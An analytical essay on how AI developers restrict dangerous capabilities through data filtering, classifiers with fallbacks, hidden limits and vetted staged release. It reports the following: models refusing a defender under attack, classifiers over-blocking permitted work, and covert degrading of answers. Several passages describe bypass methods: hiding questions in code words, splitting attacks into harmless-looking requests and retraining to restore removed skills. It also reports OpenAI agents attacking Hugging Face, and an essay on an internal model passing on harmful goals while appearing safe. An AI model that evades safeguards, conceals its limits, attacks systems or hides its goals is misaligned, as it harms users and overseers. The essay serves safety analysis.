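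An easier way around the filtering is to give the model the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models then did well. Adding circuit breaking mostly prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the information with a search engine, its user could have found it too, so the model adds little. This is less reassuring if the model can work out what a beginner needs to search for and explain the results. However, the model's ability to use information it wasn't trained on could be useful when it runs on the developer's own servers. The developer could leave the knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users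 can connect to it. Virologists would get their answers without the developer having to train a second model.

The experiment doesn't measure how much less useful filtering makes a model to virologists, which could matter a lot. The general knowledge tests left out virology. The separate test of ordinary biology did too, because virology overlaps too much with the questions about dangerous knowledge. One WMDP-Bio subject is viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Gene therapy depends on them. A filtered model's poor score on this subject counts as a success in the experiment, but a doctor developing a treatment would consider it a loss.

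The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the public WMDP-Bio test. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related knowledge, and the experiment can't rule this out.

### Models trained on DNA

Some AI models learn from genetic sequences rather than ordinary text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, can predict the effects of mutations and generate new DNA. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. As they intended, Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

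Vaccine researchers need such predictions, for example to anticipate which mutations will let a virus escape immunity. The exclusion makes the model less useful to them, though someone studying human genes or bacteria may never notice it.

Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how well the exclusion withstands retraining. They retrained Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen. It could also identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, although that virus wasn't in the new data. It scored only 0.6 on this task, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, so the retraining restored part of the ability at most. But the necessary genomes are in public databases, and better retraining may restore more.

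### Which skills a developer can leave out

These cases differ mainly in whether a model can work out the missing skill for itself. A model has to read which changes made a particular virus more infectious, because it can't work that out from being good at maths or programming. The same is true of patterns in viral genomes that appear in few other places. A developer can remove such material with little damage to unrelated abilities.

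Exploit writing depends much less on special facts. A programmer who understands how software uses memory, can read unfamiliar code and keeps testing ideas already has most of what it takes to write exploits. Those abilities also make a model good at debugging, which is one of the main things customers pay for, so removing them would make the model much less useful. If developers leave out only the hacking practice, the skill can return as the model gets better at ordinary programming.

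Many dangerous projects require both specialized knowledge and general problem-solving ability. Someone making a biological weapon needs obscure facts, but also has to plan experiments and work out why they failed. Filtering the training data can remove some of the facts, but a model's planning and troubleshooting improve with every general advance. The filter protects people only as long as the missing facts are hard to find elsewhere, so developers should focus on removing information that is specific, dangerous and not easy to find online.

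A developer can test whether leaving out the relevant material will keep working as models grow by training pairs of small models, one with the material and one without, at several sizes. If the gap in the dangerous skill stays wide at larger sizes, leaving the material out will probably keep working. If the gap narrows, as the rapid progress from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests it would for exploit writing, the developer should expect to need filters or restricted access within a few releases.

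## Blocking a capability when a user asks for it

A developer can also leave a dangerous skill in the model and block the requests that would use it. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which could write exploits and help with advanced biology. Classifiers checked requests and sent any in these areas to a weaker model. A developer can adjust this kind of block within weeks, but it also stops harmless requests, and attackers can look for ways around it.

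### Classifier, safety margin and fallback

A classifier scores each request or answer by how likely it is to fall in a restricted area. The developer picks a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. A lower threshold widens the safety margin, because it also blocks requests that only slightly resemble harmful ones.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. These invented figures show what might happen as the developer widens the margin.

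| Safety margin | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Wide | 5 of 100 | 594 of 9,900 |
| Very wide | 1 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 |

Widening the margin from narrow to wide stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 495 more harmless ones, or 33 for each harmful request stopped. Widening it again to very wide stops only 4 more harmful requests and blocks another 1,386 harmless ones, or about 347 each. This ratio usually rises as the margin widens, because the classifier catches the obvious attacks first. A better classifier can stop more harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones, but it takes time to build, while the developer can change the threshold immediately.

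A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow range of behaviour. If the classifier blocks a broad range of harmless requests close to the harmful ones, a minor jailbreak may unlock only some of those harmless requests.

With the fallback, users lose less when the classifier blocks a harmless request. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request to Fable 5 went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Developers who built their own software on Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason, unless they switched the fallback on. If Opus 4.8's answer is worth 80% of Fable 5's, blocking a harmless request loses only a fifth of the answer's value. In the table, going from narrow to wide blocking then loses the equivalent of about 7 answers for each harmful request stopped, instead of 33.

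The fallback model has to be weak at the restricted skill, or the block achieves little. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it sent blocked security requests to Opus 4.8 even though the newer Opus 5 was available, probably because Opus 5 is much better at writing exploits. Programmers whose harmless requests are blocked therefore get a less useful model than Opus 5.

### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

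Early classifiers were strong but blocked far too much. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution. A language model uses the constitution to write thousands of example requests and answers to train the classifiers. One classifier checks the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

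About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found one method that got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could hardly have sold it.

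Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with an expanded list of permitted subjects, reset thresholds and a smaller model. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own refusal training. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for people asking about chemistry. This version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

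Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found that attackers could get around this design by hiding a question in a longer text or having the model answer in code words. The classifier that read the answers never saw the questions, so it couldn't always recognise what a coded answer was about. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together, which was safer but took 50% more compute to run.

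They reduced the added compute by checking in two stages. The first stage that needs the least compute is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces while it works. The probe adds almost no compute and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
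|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the clearest improvement. If the older system added about as much computing as the one from 2025, the new one adds less than 1%. The last improvement in robustness could easily be due to chance, because the figure of 5.1 comes from a single serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, when measured against the older system in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. They compare the 0.05% with the earlier rate of 0.38%, which makes the drop look larger.

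The researchers also found that getting past a classifier can make the model less capable. On a test of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% with one of the jailbreaks and 32.3% with another. A successful attacker may therefore get much less help than the full model would give, though better jailbreaks will probably reduce its capability less.

### The launch of Fable 5

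Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which had the security blocks lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5's classifiers passed three kinds of request to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

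This block was much broader than the earlier ones, which covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure those were enough, because it had become more worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, it asked various models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its new models did better than specialised protein models, without any training for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

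A narrower classifier would have taken longer to build, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. Anthropic's product head, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). The weaker model would therefore handle some legitimate scientific and security work.

The usual measure of excessive caution barely reflected this. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of sensitive but harmless requests when accessed without the instructions Anthropic adds in its own apps. An answer from Opus 4.8 presumably didn't count as a refusal, and the tests covered general policy areas rather than professional biology. A developer that uses fallbacks should report how often they happen as well as how often the model refuses.

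### Hidden limits

One restriction was invisible to users. Fable 5 still answered requests for help with building leading AI models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them, but Anthropic deliberately made its answers less helpful. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which listed methods such as changing the user's prompt and steering the model internally. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It was concerned that Fable 5 could help other companies build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards.

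Researchers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic apologised the next day, saying it had made the wrong trade-off. By 11 June it had replaced the hidden limits with an ordinary, visible fallback.

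Hidden limits do have the advantage of not alerting attackers. An attacker who sees a block knows to try different wording, and an automated attacker can do so hundreds of times. But with a hidden limit, honest users can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the limit, a mistake or the model's inability to do the task. They won't know to try another tool, and they can't report that the limit was wrongly applied, so the developer learns less about its false positives.

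Doubt about hidden limits also affects people whose work the limits never touch. Suppose users have to check the other 99.97% of the model's work more carefully, which makes it 0.1% less valuable. That loss is more than three times the loss from making the restricted 0.03% worthless. A developer should therefore make its limits visible unless it has strong evidence that secrecy prevents serious harm.

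### Nineteen days without the model

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in the UK had lost access overnight.

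The bypass had led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write code demonstrating the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk beyond that of models already on the market.

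Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks would probably rate the Amazon bypass at zero, like the present-day Log4Shell example. Anthropic published the scale after the dispute and had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could check its claim by giving the same models the same tasks.

The government still had reason to be concerned, because an official who hears that a safeguard has failed may not know how far the failure extends. According to SiliconANGLE, White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined a request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic replied that applying such a standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. Wide safety margins make disputes like this more likely, because a developer that blocks more harmless requests gives people more harmless things to unlock and report as failures.

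The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The classifier was a poor trade on its own if weaker models could already do what it blocked, but it was easier to justify as part of getting the whole model back.

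### Loosening the block

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that the company cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and restricted subjects with experts' help, then retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and help doctors more with clinical tasks.

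Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. In these subjects, legitimate and dangerous work can look alike. For example, scientists have to grow the germ that causes a disease to make a live vaccine, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom.

Anthropic loosened the security block in September with Fable 5.1, which let users search source code for vulnerabilities but still not write exploits. Anthropic also found that the new classifiers blocked significantly less defensive coding, such as repairing known flaws. They still blocked more of it than Opus 5's classifiers did, because Anthropic gave the stronger Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin.

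### Who pays for the mistakes

The original block seems to reduce the benefit to users only slightly on average. Suppose 5% of sessions fall back to Opus 4.8, all of them harmless, and Opus 4.8 gives 80% of Fable 5's value. The loss is then 5% × 20% = 1% of the benefit. This may be slightly too high, since a session with one fallback may also include many answers from Fable 5.

In the invented model, everything except exploit writing is worth 960 units, so a 1% loss is 9.6 units. Blocking exploits prevents 29.25 units of harm and gives up 10 units of direct benefit, so the net gain after both losses is 9.65 units. If the developer refused those requests outright instead of using the fallback, the collateral loss would be 48 units and the block would do more harm than good. The block is worthwhile only if the fallback provides at least about 60% of the stronger model's value.

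By the same calculation, users lost about 1% of a year's benefit (20% × 19/365) during the June suspension, when everyone had to use something like Opus 4.8 for 19 days. The fallbacks would take a whole year to reduce the benefit by that much.

The average doesn't show how unevenly the loss is spread across users. If 5% of users are biologists and security staff, and all their sessions fall back to the weaker model while nobody else's do, the average loss is still 1%, but each of those specialists loses 20%. A specialist whose questions always go to the weaker model has no reason to choose the stronger one.

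The assumed 80% is probably also too high for these users. Opus 4.8 can explain a blood test about as well as most people need, but a stronger model helps most with difficult research. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's own scientists preferred Mythos 5's ideas in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. If Opus 4.8 gives specialists only 40% of the value, each loses 60% and the total loss rises to 3%, or 28.8 units, which is more than the 19.25 units at which withholding exploit writing stops being worthwhile.

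The August update also helped some users much more than others. If half of the original fallbacks concerned biology, cutting those by 85% would reduce the average loss from 1% to about 0.6%. But a virologist whose work remains in the restricted area gains only a better fallback model.

The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports complaints that harmless requests triggered the block and that sessions stopped partway through a task. One observer joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would withhold help from people building AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

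Anthropic largely accepted these criticisms. In August it conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It also acknowledged that the security classifiers blocked a large share of low-risk work as well as the exploit development and penetration testing they were meant to stop.

Anthropic's defence was that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. This is a good answer to anyone who would have preferred a delay. Under the same assumptions as before, 95% of sessions got the better model while Anthropic improved the classifier, and 5% did not. A delay would have kept the better model from that 95% too, which is 19 times as many sessions as the fallbacks affected. It wouldn't have helped biologists, who would have had only Opus 4.8 in both cases.

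The defence is weaker against other options Anthropic had, such as spending longer on the classifier before announcing a date, or preparing more access for vetted biologists in time for the launch. It also weakens with time, because a temporary block that lasts a year can hinder specialists more than a short delay would have. Security staff later got another option. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes giving users finished results, such as patches, without direct access to the model.

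### How well the block works

Fable 5's safeguards did well in Anthropic's own tests. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 steps. These attempts weren't designed to avoid detection, so Anthropic also built an automated attacker. It could take up to 400 turns on each short hacking task and back up whenever the classifier blocked it. It completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5.

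Anthropic also paid people to look for jailbreaks. They made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. Anthropic thinks this took around 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task, but no universal jailbreak that works on most or all tasks. The test was easier for the safeguards than a real attack because participants couldn't automate their attempts through the programming interface or go back after a block.

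The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack, but they were still working on this when the model came out. The institute cautioned that it had needed to adapt its methods, so the time it took doesn't show how Fable 5's safeguards compare with those of other models.

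Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers. The classifiers therefore seem much better at stopping people who copy a known method than experts who develop a new one. This helps against the many opportunists who rely on published methods, but less against a government or a rich criminal group.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the June update. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the export order, so its support carries some weight. But Anthropic doesn't explain in its summary how the centre tested the safeguards or what it managed to break.

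Safeguards can be worth having even if they sometimes fail. In the invented example, the block gives up 19.6 units, 10 from the lost exploit writing and 9.6 from the fallbacks. If it normally stops 90% of the preventable harm, it could fail completely for almost four months a year and still be worthwhile. That calculation is misleading for a catastrophe, because a single attack during those four months could do most of the harm the block was meant to prevent.

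Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks so slow and costly to find that it can detect an attack before anyone uses it widely, since it doesn't expect to prevent them all. To help detect attacks, it keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. For a company with confidential data, this is another drawback of the block, even if the classifier never interrupts its work.

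Attackers can also divide a task into parts that look harmless. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a working exploit from that model alone. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, but in each case a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but the same method could matter more with a stronger model whose answers to harmless-looking requests are harder to get elsewhere.

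## Staged release and access for vetted users

Under vetted access, only people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked can use a restricted capability. The developer can then help a hospital's security team and refuse a ransomware gang, even when both send the same request. A filter that judges only the wording of a request has to treat them alike. Developers often combine vetted access with staged release, in which they make a model available to more users or in stronger versions over time. Defenders then get a dangerous capability first, and the public gets it later or not at all.

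In the decision rule, vetting lowers *b*, the benefit lost by giving up the capability, because some of the people who need it most can keep using it. Giving defenders early access can also lower *H*, the expected harm, if they use the time to fix weaknesses that attackers would otherwise exploit.

### GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages that could continue almost any opening in fluent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI therefore published only a small version at first and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code.

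| Stage | Parameters | How credible readers found its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The delay gave OpenAI nine months to study the larger versions before publishing the last one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's review of the release, describes how four research institutions studied the models under special agreements. Cornell University ran the credibility survey. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

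The credibility scores approximate the marginal risk of each step. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters added 0.65 points, and the final step added only 0.19. OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to publish the full model. This makes sense, since a propagandist could already get almost as much from the August version, but the same reasoning could justify a long series of small steps.

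OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, but they had no working tools and seemed to have little technical skill. It couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay worked. If nobody did much harm with the 774-million-parameter model, releasing the slightly more convincing full model in February would probably have done little harm too.

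Critics complained that GPT-2 was easy to copy. OpenAI had admitted from the start that some researchers could reproduce the model, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling then published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version before OpenAI released the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it cost about $50,000. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, thought staged release wasn't particularly useful for work this easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

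Reproducing GPT-2 was still harder than it looked. In *Addendum*, another student who had tried admitted that his version was much weaker, although he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. On one word-prediction test, his model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 109 equally likely words, compared with 9 for the original. Some of the groups that succeeded also chose not to publish their largest models. OpenAI's delay therefore probably kept a model of this size from the public for about half a year, which would have been valuable if the model had been more dangerous.

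### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox 147 into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partial control in 29 more attempts. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

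*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists exploit writing as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release. The greatest concern was that the model could make the individual parts of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack.

Anthropic withheld far more than exploit writing, though. Mythos Preview also scored 93.9% on a software engineering test, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and 97.6% on problems from the US Mathematical Olympiad, up from 42.3%. Programmers and mathematicians had to do without these improvements because of a skill most of them would never use. Anthropic said in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. So the second premise, that the developer can separate the dangerous part from the rest, did not hold, because no filter was good enough. Six days after Anthropic's statement,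 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company had made enough progress on safeguards to plan a general release.

In the meantime, Anthropic gave defenders access through Project Glasswing. The Decoder lists eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and reports that more than 40 other organisations also got access. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) describes an expansion in June that added another 150 organisations to the initial group of about 50.

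Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source security. After the free usage, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a scan that uses 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens costs $375.

### What the head start bought

The defenders' head start lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. That is less than the 90 days Anthropic normally allows before it publishes details of a flaw. Defenders kept some advantage after the release because Fable 5's filters blocked exploit writing.

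Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't check most of this work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's public record.

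The public record covers open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the current figures on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) quoted the earlier figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
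| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, maintainers patched about 100, and the backlog tripled. Some of the flaws in it aren't real, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an independent check. But Anthropic had already described maintainers as overloaded in May, when some asked it to slow down.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September, and Poireault (2026) repeats the figure of 217 in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have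 released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, though many users may not have installed the fixes yet.

VulnCheck's doubts about accuracy are harder to answer. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings it had outside firms review were real, but that figure covers only about 17% of all findings and includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports that Anthropic sent them, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Sorting through such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on real flaws.

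VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it traces to Anthropic, and doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. The low count is weak evidence for that doubt, because a successful head start would also leave attackers with few flaws to exploit. The 1,654 duplicates in the ledger are more worrying. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a flaw goes unrepaired, the more likely someone else is to find it. If many of the duplicates are flaws that other people found independently, attackers with similar models could find them too.

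The best repair figures come from Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was publicly available with some safeguards against misuse. Companies using it through Claude Security, a tool for scanning their own code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in seven months. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. A head start therefore helps people most when they can repair what they find. For others, a longer head start would achieve little without more people to check reports and write patches.

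### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI came much closer than Anthropic to withholding only the dangerous skill. It released Astra to the public within four weeks of first warning that the model might be critically dangerous, but let only selected users use it for advanced security work.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls |
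| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under new safety requirements |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and limited access to advanced security work |
| 3 September | Released Astra to the public with stronger safeguards |

The stricter controls in August included isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection of the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing a model because of its hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns.

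The safeguards also use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them.

By September, OpenAI had strong evidence that the danger was real. Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary account full control. On a test with 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

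According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, the public version has safeguards meant to stop people from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and it refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the first testers with full access were people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI didn't name the others. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders, once it was confident that the safeguards allowed defensive work without helping attackers too much.

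Most users therefore lost only a few weeks. The restriction mainly affects security staff outside the programme, and OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the restriction would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a model for internal use. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* described a model that seemed more powerful than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, computer tasks and generating data. The company saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

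Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release. It also kept the model's benefits for its own work, so Model 2 shouldn't count as a capability given up for safety. Keeping a model inside the company prevents the public from misusing it, but the developer's own staff and systems remain exposed to any harm the model causes.

### Who gets in

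Most of the first Glasswing partners were among the largest companies in the world. Starting with them makes some sense, because a repair to Windows or Firefox protects everyone who installs it. But those repairs don't fix the code of a small company that built its own payment system. Such a company could afford the $375 for a large scan, but it needs an invitation first.

Developers also have commercial reasons to choose some partners over others. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes letting a neutral third party, such as a "staged release board", decide who gets early access. This would also help outside auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access for publishing unflattering results. But a board could be slow, which matters when the whole head start lasts nine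 weeks.

Without the right access, a defender can be refused help during an attack. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. An approval process that takes weeks is useless to a company under attack. Developers could reduce this problem by vetting likely targets in advance and offering quick temporary approval in emergencies.

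Access has since widened. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program in October to create the three tiers described earlier. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program extends vetting to biology. Vetting may matter less for protection there, because refusing dangerous requests probably hurts defenders less in biology than in computer security. But biologists still need an exception for ordinary research that a filter can't tell from dangerous work.

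### When vetting fails

Every additional user increases the chance that the restricted capability reaches an attacker. Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance a year of letting someone misuse its access, perhaps through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one failure a year is then about 22% with 50 partners and about 63% with 200. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* notes that reports of attempts to access Mythos Preview without authorisation appeared within weeks of its announcement.

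The damage from a failure depends on what the intruder gets. The developer can close a misused account, but it can't recall stolen weights. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Vetting can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails. One misused account gives an attacker some help until the developer notices, while a public release without safeguards would give everyone the same help indefinitely.

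### What the public doesn't learn

Delay also leaves people who would never use the restricted skill unaware of what AI can do. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

The argument is that a check before public release can come too late, because an AI company uses its best model internally to help build the next one. If that model has harmful goals, or serves the interests of a few people, it may pass those goals on to its successor. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, the successor may be able to appear safe, and competition may make it hard to hold back. Delaying public release would also leave governments and outside researchers less time to understand the technology, and give insiders more power over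 everyone else.

The timing of Mythos Preview illustrates the concern. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February, six weeks before its announcement and 15 weeks before the launch of Fable 5. The essay argues tentatively that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training, because models at that level posed little risk of a global catastrophe.

The essay also gives reasons to delay release. Holding back a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces misuse in the short term. Public release lets rivals use the model for their own AI research, which could speed up development everywhere. This is plausibly the biggest drawback, according to the essay. Its overall conclusion is cautious, and the part about AI systems passing on harmful goals is hard to test.

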